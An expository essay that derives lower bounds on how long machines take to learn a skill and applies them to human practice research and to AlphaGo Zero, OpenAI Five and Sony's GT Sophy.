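# How fast machines can gain expertise by learning without pause, and how far physical experience limits them

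## How practice hours, copies, speed and delay determine learning time

Mastering chess or the violin usually takes years, partly because people can practise hard for only a few hours a day. A computer program that learns from experience can practise day and night. Its developers can run many copies at once and merge what the copies learn. In a simulator, a copy can also go through a week of events in an hour.

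These advantages matter to a long-running argument about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could pass from roughly human to far superhuman capability, a period called takeoff. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) reviewed the research on human expertise and found no practical lower bound on the time a machine would need to become superhuman. He therefore could not rule out AI systems becoming dominant actors within days or weeks. He was responding in part to Bill Hibbard, who had argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. It may be true that nobody can give a useful lower bound for AI capability as a whole, but it is fairly easy to write down two for a particular skill.

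### Two lower bounds on wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is time as a calendar or clock measures it, however much practice fits into it. Experience is the practice a learner receives, counted in hours, games, trials or miles as the task itself would take. A thousand one-hour games are a thousand hours of experience, even if a simulator gets through them in a minute. The first bound relates the two:

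T ≥ E / (N × s × d × e)

- T is the wall-clock time until the learner reaches some chosen level of skill.
- E is the experience it needs to get there.
- N is the number of parallel copies, meaning instances of one learner that practise at the same time and pool what they learn.
- s is the speed factor: how many hours of experience one copy passes through in an hour of wall-clock time while it practises. A value of 1 means real time.
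- d is the duty cycle, the share of each day in which the learner is practising. Four hours a day is a duty cycle of one sixth.
- e is the efficiency of pooling, between 0 and 1: what an hour of pooled experience is worth compared with an hour that a single learner gathers by itself.

One copy collects s × d hours of experience per hour of real time, N copies collect N times as much, and imperfect pooling discounts the total by e. Dividing E by that rate gives the learning time. This time is a lower bound because the formula leaves out breakdowns, failed training runs and false starts.

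The term e will usually fall as the number of copies, N, rises, because copies that practise at the same moment start with the same knowledge and so tend to make the same mistakes and learn overlapping lessons. A single learner playing two games in a row could correct a mistake after the first and use the second to learn something new. Doubling the number of copies will therefore usually save less than half the time.

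The second bound is

T ≥ R × L

where R is the number of sequential rounds and L is the shortest time one round can take. A sequential round is a batch of trials that the learner cannot choose until it knows the results of the previous batch. L includes the feedback delay, the time between an action and the result from which the learner can learn. Take a plant breeder who picks the parents of each generation from the last harvest. At one harvest a year, ten generations take ten years, on one field or on a thousand. Extra fields make each round more informative, and a wide batch can sometimes replace several narrow ones, which lowers R. They do nothing to L.

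Learning takes at least as long as the larger of the two bounds. Suppose a skill requires 10,000 hours of experience and a hundred rounds of one day each, which makes the second bound 100 days. Four copies that run without pause in real time and pool their experience perfectly gather the 10,000 hours in about 104 days. A fifth copy lowers the first bound to 83 days, but the rounds still take 100 days, so adding copies beyond the fifth saves no time.

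A higher speed factor can shrink both numbers only if the whole loop of action and result runs inside the simulator. The learner then has to apply its simulated training in the physical world. Engineers call this step sim-to-real transfer, and it sometimes fails.

### Ten thousand hours without a pause

Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* (2008) popularized the idea that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice. Research on human learners shows that this is not a reliable rule, but 10,000 is a convenient round number.

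At 4 hours a day, 10,000 hours of practice take 2,500 days, or about 6.8 years. A machine practising 24 hours a day finishes in about 417 days, 6 times as fast. Someone who practises full-time, 2,000 hours a year, needs 5 years, and the machine is about 4.4 times as fast as that. If expertise takes ten years, as the old rule of thumb has it, a person practises 2.7 hours a day and the machine is 8.8 times as fast.

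Never stopping speeds up learning by a factor of 24 divided by the human's daily practice hours. This factor exceeds ten only against people who average less than 2.4 hours a day, such as children in their first years with an instrument. Against a committed adult, it stays in single digits. Any larger gain has to come from more copies, a higher speed factor or a smaller E. Fitting the 10,000 hours into a single day, for instance, would require N × s × e to reach 417. Sotala estimates that the Go program AlphaGo was about twenty times ahead of the professional Lee Sedol in learning time, which is more than continuous running alone can explain.

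### How much practice people need

The evidence on daily limits comes largely from the psychologist Anders Ericsson. In 1993 he and two colleagues published the study behind Gladwell's 10,000-hour figure, which looked at thirty violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. They used the term deliberate practice for activities whose sole purpose is to improve performance, and argued that it is so tiring that people can do only a limited amount each day. Earlier experiments with 1 to 8 hours of daily practice had found essentially no benefit beyond 4 hours and less benefit beyond 2. For typing, the useful amount seemed closer to 1 hour.

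The violinists kept diaries for a week. The two stronger groups practised alone for about 3.5 hours a day, in sessions that averaged 80 minutes, and the weakest group for 1.3 hours. All musical activities together averaged 50.6 hours a week across the three groups. Counting all of that time as practice, instead of only the stronger groups' time alone, doubles the human duty cycle from 0.15 to 0.30 and roughly halves the gain from never stopping, from 6.9 to 3.3.

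The lifetime totals are less reliable because they rest on people's memories of how much they practised years ago. The Berlin students overestimated even their current practice. The two stronger groups put a typical week at 29.8 hours, but their diaries showed 24.3. Debriefing suggested that many had given the number of hours they aimed for. By their own estimates, the best violinists had practised for 7,410 hours by the age of 18, the good ones for 5,301 and the weakest group for 3,420.

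Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin study with 39 violin students in Cleveland, and this time the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to. Accumulated practice no longer rose with each level of skill. Its overall effect was still substantial, though considerably smaller than in Berlin. Both samples are small, and Macnamara and Maitra stress this about their own.

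Chess gives a better idea of how much practice hours vary. Among 34 Argentinian players whose rise to master level can be dated from rating lists, the average was 11,053 hours of study and play, close to the popular figure of 10,000, but the range was 3,016 to 23,608. Some other players put in more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The eightfold spread among the masters is wider than the sixfold gain from practising 24 hours a day instead of 4. The master with the fewest hours would have needed 2.1 years at 4 hours a day, while the one with the most would have needed 2.7 years practising without a pause.

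Practice explains only part of the difference in performance between people. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 157 effect sizes from studies with more than 11,000 participants. Deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions, as restated in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, 2016). Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014) gives about 12% across all fields. *Corrigendum* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2018) corrected the analysis behind these percentages, and in 2019 Macnamara and Maitra used 23% for music.

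These low percentages describe differences between people, so they don't show that practice hardly matters. Macnamara and Maitra call it indisputable that a given learner improves with experience, and that improvement is what matters for a machine whose developers compare it with its own earlier versions. But because the percentages are low, there is no fixed human value of E to look up and divide by 24.

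*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier research mostly looked at young and sub-elite performers. Macnamara, a member of that team, explains in Scientific American's *Here’s how much practice you need to become the best* that the Berlin students with their 10,000 hours were not world-class. She adds that people who reach the very top often started their discipline later than performers one level below. They had also practised less in it and more in other disciplines. This is a correlation, and a researcher outside the team noted that it leaves out money and coaching. Still, it suggests that part of the experience behind the highest skill comes from other activities, which an hour count for one discipline misses.

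### Rest and feedback

Four hours of practice leave twenty hours in the day, and it is tempting to score all twenty as waste that a machine would avoid. Some of that time does work. Sleep stabilises and strengthens what a person has recently learned, which psychologists call consolidation, and a given number of practice hours generally teaches more when it is spread over many days than when it comes in one block. In one extended training experiment, twice as many trials per session produced no extra learning. The Berlin violinists seem to have arranged their lives accordingly. The two stronger groups slept 8.6 hours a day against 7.8 for the weakest group and napped about three times as much, and the students rated sleep as highly relevant to their playing. (This does not prove that the sleep made them better, of course. They may simply have been more tired.)

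The human E of 10,000 hours counts only practice, but the learning also depends on the sleep between sessions. A person who could practise around the clock would probably need more hours. Machines don't need sleep, but they also have to turn raw experience into skill, often by replaying stored experience many times, which takes computing time. If a machine has to stop practising to do this, its duty cycle falls below 1. The factor of 6 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

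Hours of practice teach a learner little without good feedback. In a 1992 list that Sotala reproduces, the psychologist James Shanteau put weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions whose experts perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges and stock brokers among those whose experts perform badly. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon finds out whether each forecast was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different task each time and may never find out whether the analysis was right.

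Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it requires a domain with stable relationships between cues and outcomes, and prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Hours of practice without such feedback add nothing toward E. If the domain has no stable relationships, there is nothing to learn, so E has no finite value and neither copies nor speed will help. Long-range political forecasting may be such a domain. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for fifteen years and found them no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

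Better feedback can also save time without any change in the duty cycle. A batter may see 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour baseball game, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher. That is at least twenty times as many chances to learn per hour, a bigger gain than never sleeping would give. Data on Argentinian chess players allow a rougher comparison. Each tenfold increase in the hours they had spent playing and studying with others was associated with about 243 more rating points, and ever having had a coach with 168. Taken at face value, six times the practice would add about 190 points, not much more than having had a coach. This evidence is limited, since strong players may practise more, or find coaches more easily, because they are strong.

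The second bound depends on delay. If a clinician learns whether a treatment worked only after six months, and must revise her judgement twenty times before it becomes reliable, she needs ten years. Seeing more patients at once shortens this only if the extra patients reduce the number of revisions.

In his answer to Hibbard, Sotala argues that a machine could avoid waiting for feedback by studying records that already contain it. Chess players improve mostly by going through published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and checking it. A machine could study recorded conversations, scientific papers and old games in the same way, and many at once. This seems right, but records only hold the results of what other people tried, so a learner can't use them to test ideas that nobody has tried. Sotala concedes that physics would probably need new experiments.

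### Sample efficiency

So far the machine and the human have needed the same E. Usually they do not. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and a learner with poor sample efficiency can lose everything it gains from copies and speed. If a machine needs k times as much experience as a person who practises 4 hours a day, then by the first bound its advantage in wall-clock time is at most

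6 × N × s × e / k

With k = 1,000, running continuously makes up a factor of 6, so copies and speed must together supply a factor of about 167 for the machine to match a human's learning time. The table applies the first bound to a skill that takes a human 10,000 hours to learn.

| Learner | Experience needed (hours) | N × s × e | Hours a day | Wall-clock time, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 6.8 years |
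| One machine in real time | 10,000 | 1 | 24 | 417 days |
| 100 copies in real time, e = 0.5 | 10,000 | 50 | 24 | 8.3 days |
| One machine in real time, k = 1,000 | 10 million | 1 | 24 | about 1,140 years |
| 1,000 copies at ten times real time, e = 0.5, k = 1,000 | 10 million | 5,000 | 24 | 83 days |

The learners in the last two rows are equally inefficient, but one finishes within a season because it trains in a simulator on a large computer. Without a simulator, and with only a handful of machines, a learner this inefficient would take too long to be practical.

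How far machines must lag behind people in sample efficiency is disputed. In the revised manuscript of his paper, Sotala comes close to defining intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will bring the most reward. He accepts that the deep learning systems of his day trained on vast datasets, but argues that a future system might learn from less data than a human needs. People already differ greatly in how much they learn from the same experience, and some child prodigies reach an adult professional's level without comparable time in training. Working memory and attention to one's own errors seem to account for part of this, and he thinks research could improve the machine equivalents of both. The width of the birth canal and the supply of energy, among other things, limit the human brain, and it would be odd if those limits happened to coincide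 with the point where further intelligence stops helping a learner.

I̶t is a fair argument against treating human sample efficiency as a maximum.

 It gives no method for reaching that level and no date, and Sotala offers it only as plausible.

Part of the dispute is about which hours to count. A program that starts from random settings knows nothing, while a ten-year-old at her first chess lesson has already spent about 55,000 hours, at fifteen waking hours a day, looking, moving and talking. Whether those hours belong in E depends on the purpose, but they plainly help. Sotala cites research in which children who had already learned one instrument learned a second one faster, partly because reading music no longer took effort. Adding the childhood hours to 10,000 hours of practice brings the human total to 65,000, which reduces a thousandfold lag to about 150-fold. If a machine also brings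 earlier training to a new task, its E for that task falls too. A ratio between human and machine sample efficiency therefore means little without knowing what each had already learned.

Developers can copy a trained program as often as their hardware allows, whereas every violinist has to practice for herself. Neither bound accounts for this advantage. If a person needs 10,000 hours to learn a skill and a machine needs 10 million, training the machine once and running a thousand copies takes the same total practice as training a thousand people. Copying doesn't shorten the initial training, so the first copy still can't be ready sooner than the two bounds allow.

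## Go and Dota 2, learned in fast simulators

The board game Go is close to ideal for fast learning because a computer can apply the rules exactly and almost instantly, and the winner is clear as soon as a game ends. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. It had begun by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with only the rules, and after a day and a half it was stronger than the version that beat Lee.

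### Self-play in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, which means that the program played both sides of every game and trained on the results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, receives a board position. It outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of who will win.
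2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 short simulations, favouring moves that look good so far or that it has rarely tried, and uses the network to judge the positions it reaches. The moves it visited most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, π.
3. The program picks a move from π and carries on until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
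4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and −πᵀ log p penalises giving a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small so that the network does not memorise its games, and c sets the strength of this term.

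Searching ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can improve by imitating the search, without people supplying the right moves. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. Within 24 hours it was beating a network of the same design that DeepMind had trained to predict human experts' moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. In a second run, a larger network played 29 million games over 40 days. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

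The network trained on 64 graphics processors and 19 servers, but Silver and colleagues do not say how many machines played the games. The four TPUs (Google's AI chips) they mention were in the single machine that ran the finished program during its matches. The three days also do not include a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search.

### From games to years

If a game of Go takes an hour, a person who played 4 hours a day would need about 3,400 years to play 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero played that many in three days, about 410,000 times as fast, and this speed-up has three parts.

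- **Duty cycle.** Playing 24 hours a day instead of 4 gives a factor of 6.
- **Speed factor.** The program spent about 0.4 seconds on each move. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which also points out the missing machine count, assumes 211 moves a game. At that length a game takes 84 seconds, so one copy ran at about 43 times human speed.
- **Parallel copies.** Playing 4.9 million games of 84 seconds in 72 hours requires about 1,600 games in progress at any time.

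If a human game takes two hours, the speed factor and the number of human years both double. The number of copies stays the same because it depends only on how fast the program played. In *Zero performance*, a contributor to a computer Go mailing list cites an estimate of more than 1,500 TPUs for self-play, which is consistent with this number of copies if each game kept about one chip busy.

Most of the gain therefore came from running many copies. A single copy at the same speed would have needed 13 years, or possibly less if playing the games one after another had let it learn more from each.

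The need to play in sequential rounds hardly limited the speed of learning. The best network played games in batches of 25,000, so 4.9 million games make 196 batches. If each batch had to wait for the one before, and all the games in a batch ran at the same time, 196 batches of 84 seconds would take about 4.6 hours. This ignores the time for training the network, and in practice playing and training overlapped. But it is far below the actual 72 hours, which suggests that DeepMind could have finished sooner with more machines.

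Later in 2017 DeepMind used more machines, generating games on 5,000 TPUs for its program AlphaZero, which applied a general version of the method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached superhuman play within 24 hours. For chess, *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it reached a superhuman level after about 20 million games in 4 hours, and beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, after 44 million games in 9 hours. At an hour a game, 20 million games would take about 2,300 years of non-stop play.

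### Sotala's twenty-fold estimate

Sotala wrote before AlphaGo Zero appeared, so he compared Lee with the program that beat him. He estimated that the program's various versions had trained for maybe a year in total, while Lee had been a professional for 21 years, since 1995. He rounded this to a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed.

The ratio compares calendar time and doesn't account for how much each played. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), AlphaGo trained on 160,000 games between human experts and then on 100 million or more games against itself. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo needed at least 2,000 times as many. To learn in a twentieth of the time, it had to play about 40,000 times as fast as Lee. Running continuously accounts for a factor of 6, and the remaining factor of nearly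 7,000 came from running copies in parallel and playing each game faster.

Lee had trained intensively before he turned professional, so counting from 1995 makes AlphaGo's advantage look too small. But AlphaGo's year of training does not include the time DeepMind's researchers spent designing the program. Lee and AlphaGo also learned different amounts. Lake and colleagues note that people can pick up the basics of Go from a little instruction and a few games, and they doubt that what AlphaGo learned would carry over to other board sizes as flexibly as a person's knowledge does.

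The figure was also out of date within a year or so. AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, about 2,500 times shorter than the same 21 years, although its 4.9 million games were still nearly 100 times as many as Lee's 50,000. Lee needed fewer games partly because he could learn from teachers and books what people had discovered over thousands of years of playing Go. AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything itself, and it did so in a different order from people. It understood ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn, only late in its training.

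Sotala suggests that a twenty-fold advantage would matter particularly in novel situations, where people have little experience to draw on. AlphaGo is weak evidence for that, because it learned quickly in calendar time only by playing 100 million simulated games, and there might be no simulator for a truly novel situation.

### Forty-five thousand years of Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight in real time over a map that each team sees only in part. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five on the game through self-play. A game lasts about 45 minutes, in which the system made about 20,000 decisions for each character it controlled. The latest version played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest, so that it would not lose its ability to beat strategies it no longer met.

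In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, a team called OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although this counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. The system played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes (playable characters), and hand-written rules chose which items to buy. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but the system learned the new ones too slowly to reach professional level in time.

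OpenAI put the system's total experience at about 45,000 years of play over ten months, or 250 years a day. The daily figure fits an average over the 180 days on which the system trained; the average over all ten months is about 150 years a day. In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of play, the system still lost both its games against professionals at Dota 2's main tournament.

Each copy of Dota 2 ran at about half real time. OpenAI explained in 2018 that the game's logic takes milliseconds to advance one step, whereas a Go program needs nanoseconds. Berner and colleagues found that at half speed they could run slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines, so slowing each game down increased the total amount of play. At that speed, generating 250 years of play a day requires about 180,000 simultaneous games, which is close to the largest number of processor cores they list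 for running the game, 172,800.

The table starts with a person and adds the machine's advantages one at a time. It assumes that a given amount of play is worth the same in every row.

| Way of practising | 4.9 million one-hour games of Go | 45,000 years of Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 4 hours a day | 3,400 years | 270,000 years |
| One copy in real time, without a pause | 560 years | 45,000 years |
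| One copy at the speed it actually ran | 13 years | 90,000 years |
| All copies together | 3 days | 180 days |
| Including interruptions | 3 days | 10 months |

OpenAI Five learned to beat the Dota 2 world champions in only ten months, but it practiced nearly 40,000 times as much as a professional player with 10,000 hours of practice. It fit that practice into ten months almost entirely by running many copies at once.

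### Twenty changes in ten months

The 180 days of training took ten months because OpenAI restarted it and sometimes had to go back to an earlier version. The final system could have been trained in less than 180 days.

OpenAI was still building the system while it trained. The engineers added game features, gave the network new information and enlarged it. Valve, which makes Dota 2, also kept changing the game, and OpenAI had to adopt one new version eight days before the match against OG. Restarting training each time would have taken months, so the engineers used a method they called surgery to transfer a trained network into a new design without losing its skill. When they gave a network extra inputs, for example, they set the new connections to zero, so that it played exactly as before and could then learn to use the new information.

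They performed more than twenty of these surgeries, about one every two weeks, and many other attempts failed. After each surgery, the network learned nothing for several hours while the training system settled. They introduced new actions gradually, because a sudden change could lower the network's skill and force it to relearn much of its strategy.

After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch with the final code and game version. This run, called Rerun, took two months and about 20% of the original computing, and it won over 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five. So about eight of the original ten months were spent working out how to train the system and keeping up with changes to the game. OpenAI could not have skipped those months, because it needed what it learned in them to reach the final design. Surgery still saved a lot of time. Twenty fresh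 starts of two months each would have taken 40 months, although the team would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a fresh start.

### Eight times the machines, 2.5 times the speed

Berner and colleagues tested how much additional copies helped by varying the batch size, the amount of play behind each update of the network. They increased the number of machines in proportion, so doubling the batch roughly doubled the computing power used. With a batch eight times as large, the network reached a fixed skill level about 2.5 times as fast. They estimate from this that Rerun, which took two months, would have taken five with the smaller batch.

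In the formula for wall-clock time, the efficiency of pooling fell to about 0.31 of its value with the smaller batch. Each doubling of the number of machines cut the training time by roughly a quarter, whereas perfect pooling would have halved it.

The gain was less than proportional because nearly identical copies of the network learn some of the same things. A larger batch of games gives a more precise estimate of how to change the network, but each batch still allows only one update before the improved network has to play new games. Other kinds of machine learning show the same diminishing returns.

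The 2.5 figure comes from early in training, and the gain seemed to grow as the network became more skilled. The researchers also kept settings such as the learning rate the same for every batch size, and they lacked the resources to repeat most of the runs. Larger batches may therefore have helped more in the later months than in this test.

Learning also slowed when data reached the network late. Dota games run at half speed could take up to two hours, and at first the machines sent in their data only when a game had finished. By then the network had gone through thousands of updates, and the old data often did more harm than good. In the final system, the machines sent about half a minute of play at a time and fetched a new version of the network about once a minute. Even a delay of a few minutes had a noticeable effect, although the experiment lasted months.

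OpenAI also couldn't reduce the amount of play it needed by reusing data. Training on each piece two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and when each piece was used about six times, the most in any run, the network stopped improving at a low level of skill. Berner and colleagues take this as a sign that their methods had poor sample efficiency.

### Learning from fewer games

Both systems are now dated, and later programs make better use of their games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) credits KataGo, an open-source Go program, with substantially reducing the computing that AlphaZero's method needs by changing the search, the training and the network. It also cautions that the best way to divide computing between more games and deeper search may differ between Go and chess.

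AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, which takes a lot of computation when games are long. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes programs that instead start some games partway through. One of them, Go-Exploit, learned from less play than AlphaZero and became stronger in Connect Four and in Go on a 9×9 board. Both games are much simpler than full-size Go, where the reduction in play could be different.

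A program can learn from very few games if the aim is modest. FUSc#, a chess program from 2008, improved considerably after 119 games, but according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, its rating peaked at about 2,000, roughly the level of a strong club player.

### When nobody can write down the rules

AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules and used it to search ahead and to score its games. OpenAI Five practised in the same game in which it later faced OG. Neither system had to work out the rules of its world from experiments or transfer its skill from a simulation to the real thing. Their results show that a machine with an exact simulator can fit centuries of practice into days or months, but not how quickly it could learn a task whose rules nobody can write down.

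Sotala makes a similar distinction between Go, which a computer can simulate perfectly, and social interaction, where a simulated person is only as realistic as the machine's current understanding of people. Dota 2 is a small example, because the simulator contained the game but not its human players. An early OpenAI agent beat other programs but did badly against people. It began to beat people after OpenAI randomly varied the health, speed and other properties of the game's characters during training. The finished system still lost 42 public games to 29 different teams.

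OpenAI warned that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. Some games, such as the racing game Gran Turismo, also run only in real time. A thousand machines practising in real time without a pause would take about seven months to play AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games, at an hour each, and 45 years to gather as much experience as OpenAI Five.

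## Gran Turismo, practised only in real time

Gran Turismo Sport is a racing simulator for the PlayStation 4, and its best players compete in official world championships. The game runs only at normal speed, so the speed factor is always 1. A machine can complete a given amount of practice sooner than a person only by driving day and night or by driving many cars at once.

Sony's research company, Sony AI, did both to train GT Sophy, a program that beat a team of four of the world's best players in October 2021. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, report that its lap times on a track stopped improving after about ten days and more than 45,000 hours of driving.

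### Two hundred cars on ten consoles

A console can run one race with up to 20 cars, and GT Sophy could drive all of them. To learn fast laps, it used ten consoles, which makes up to 200 copies. The training worked like this:

1. Ten times a second, a separate computer for each console read each car's speed, position and tyre loads, along with the shape of the next six seconds or so of track. It sent back a steering command and a throttle or brake command.
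2. It passed a record of what happened, with a reward, to a central machine. This machine stored up to 10 million such records from all the cars.
3. The central machine drew random batches of records and trained two kinds of neural network on them. The critic learned to predict how much reward would follow an action. The actor, which drove the cars, learned to choose actions that the critic rated highly.
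4. After every 6,000 updates, the central machine sent the latest actor to all the consoles.

GT Sophy's critic predicted a spread of possible rewards instead of a single average. Wurman and colleagues found that without this change to a standard algorithm, it would not have beaten the best human lap on Lago Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

The cars kept driving while the networks trained, so learning from the records took no time away from practice. Storing the records also let the machine use each one many times, which was useful because replaying old driving takes only computing and nobody could speed up the driving itself. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier agent that practised with 80 cars on four consoles. In 100 seconds the cars produced 80,000 records, and meanwhile the learner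 drew about 21 million samples from its store, using each record about 260 times on average. In contrast, even a little reuse slowed OpenAI Five's learning.

### Rewards for speed and fair driving

GT Sophy's main reward was the number of metres it had advanced along the track since the last observation. It earned nothing for progress made off the track. Wurman and colleagues added several other terms by hand:

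- **Leaving the track or hitting a wall.** The penalty was the time spent off the track or against the wall, multiplied by the square of the car's speed. On the fastest track, the off-track penalty used the speed itself.
- **Passing.** The agent gained reward for every metre it gained on a nearby opponent and lost reward for every metre the opponent gained on it.
- **Collisions.** Any contact with another car brought a penalty, whoever was at fault. Hitting a car from behind brought a further one, which grew with the square of the difference in speed.

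The passing reward was necessary because an agent rewarded only for progress could do well by following a fast opponent without risking an overtake. The collision penalties were harder to get right because human stewards consider context when they decide who is to blame for a crash. The researchers tried writing rules that assigned blame more accurately, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, so the researchers settled on penalising every collision.

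### Ten days of practice

GT Sophy could complete slow laps after an hour of training, according to Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer*. After eight hours it was about as fast as the game's built-in drivers, and after a day it was close to the top 10% of human players, so it must have overtaken the typical player within the first day. Wurman and colleagues report that it was faster than 95% of players after a day or two, and that it then spent nine or more days, most of its training, taking tenths of a second off its lap times.

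The time needed also varied by chance. Wurman and colleagues trained 15 agents on Lago Maggiore from different random starting settings. All of them beat the best human lap, most within 10 days, but the slowest took 25.

The table shows how long 45,000 hours of driving would take with each advantage added in turn.

| Way of practising | Time for 45,000 hours of driving |
|---|---|
| One person, 4 hours a day | 31 years |
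| One car, 24 hours a day | 5.1 years |
| One console with 20 cars | 94 days |
| Ten consoles with 20 cars each | 9.4 days |

Driving without a pause shortens the time needed by a factor of 6, and using copies shortens it by a further factor of 200. Running many cars on each console gives a factor of 20, which adding consoles multiplies by 10. One of the ten consoles was mostly used to test the agent, and excluding it would raise the last figure in the table to 10.4 days. The table treats every hour as equally useful, although a single car might have needed fewer hours in total.

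Some drivers at this level practise for less than 4 hours a day. GTPlanet's *Here’s How Many Hours the Top GT Sport FIA Competitors Play the Game* gives 4.16 hours a day for Igor Fraga, the 2018 world champion, and 2.42 for Ryota Kokubun, who later raced against GT Sophy. One of the drivers interviewed in Toyota Gazoo Racing's *YAMANAKA TOMOAKI / KAWAKAMI KANATA* practises for about three hours, two to three times a week. A machine that practised without pause would get about 6, 10 and 22 times as much practice as these three drivers, respectively.

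Fraga had driven for a total of 98 days, or about 2,350 hours, which took him a year and a half at his daily rate. GT Sophy drove about 19 times as much. A single car running day and night would have taken more than three times as long as Fraga, but GT Sophy used 200 copies and finished its driving about 60 times as fast as he did.

The nineteenfold difference in experience is rough. Fraga also raced real cars and played other simulators, and GTPlanet notes that his recorded hours may include some downtime. But those hours covered everything he drove in the game, while GT Sophy spent its 45,000 hours driving one car on one track.

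The amount of practice needed also depends on the target. The agent that Fuchs and colleagues trained beat the fastest of more than 52,000 players on its track after 56 to 73 hours of training, or roughly 4,800 hours of driving on average, only about twice Fraga's total. But its skill was narrow. On a different track, without retraining, it got stuck in a hairpin bend and could not finish the lap.

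### Fast laps and a lost race

In the summer of 2021, three top drivers tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times, one on each track. They could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove, but all three lost, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. GT Sophy reacted faster than a person, so Wurman and colleagues retrained it on Lago Maggiore with delays of up to a quarter of a second, and it still beat the best human lap.

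One of the three, Valerio Gallo, later improved his own best time by almost 0.3 seconds, making it slightly faster than the lap that had beaten him. Extra practice may explain this, but the drivers said they had learned from the agent's racing lines. If so, watching the agent gave him part of the benefit of its 45,000 hours.

On 2 July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the best players. By then Sony AI had trained the agent in traffic, using 21 consoles for 7 to 12 days. GT Sophy won the first two races, but the human team took first and second place in the third, which counted double, and won the event by 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults:

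- **A spin.** The agent used one network for driving alone and another for driving in traffic. One car switched between them in the middle of a corner, at a speed and position that the second network could not handle. The developers replaced the pair with a single, deeper network.
- **Slow pursuit.** GT Sophy drove too slowly when an opponent was some way ahead, because it had rarely practised with a car 30 to 75 metres in front. The developers added such situations to its training. They also removed an input that showed only whether there was a car somewhere ahead, on which the agent had come to rely too much.
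- **A surrendered place.** On the last lap, GT Sophy passed Tomoaki Yamanaka and then braked as he came back at it. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it had passed them, so it had little practice in defending a position. The developers trained better opponents.

Longer training would probably not have fixed the second and third faults, since the agent would have kept meeting the same opponents in the same situations. In the rematch on 21 October, the improved agent took first and second place in all three races and won by 104 points to 52. One of its cars slid off at the start of the last race and fell to last place, but still won.

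### A hundred and eleven days of redesign

The two events were 111 days apart, and training a racing agent took 7 to 12 days. If the developers had to see the result of one full run before designing the next, they had time for 9 to 15 rounds. According to Gran Turismo's website, they had access to more than 1,000 consoles, enough for almost 50 full runs at a time. The extra consoles let them compare many designs in each round but did not shorten the rounds. Because the game runs in real time, both the agent and the researchers learned more slowly.

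They could have used more of those consoles to train a single agent. A thousand consoles with 20 cars each could drive 45,000 hours in less than two and a half hours. But in the published set-up one central machine made all the updates, one after another, so the gain would have been much smaller than a hundredfold, as it was when OpenAI Five trained on more machines.

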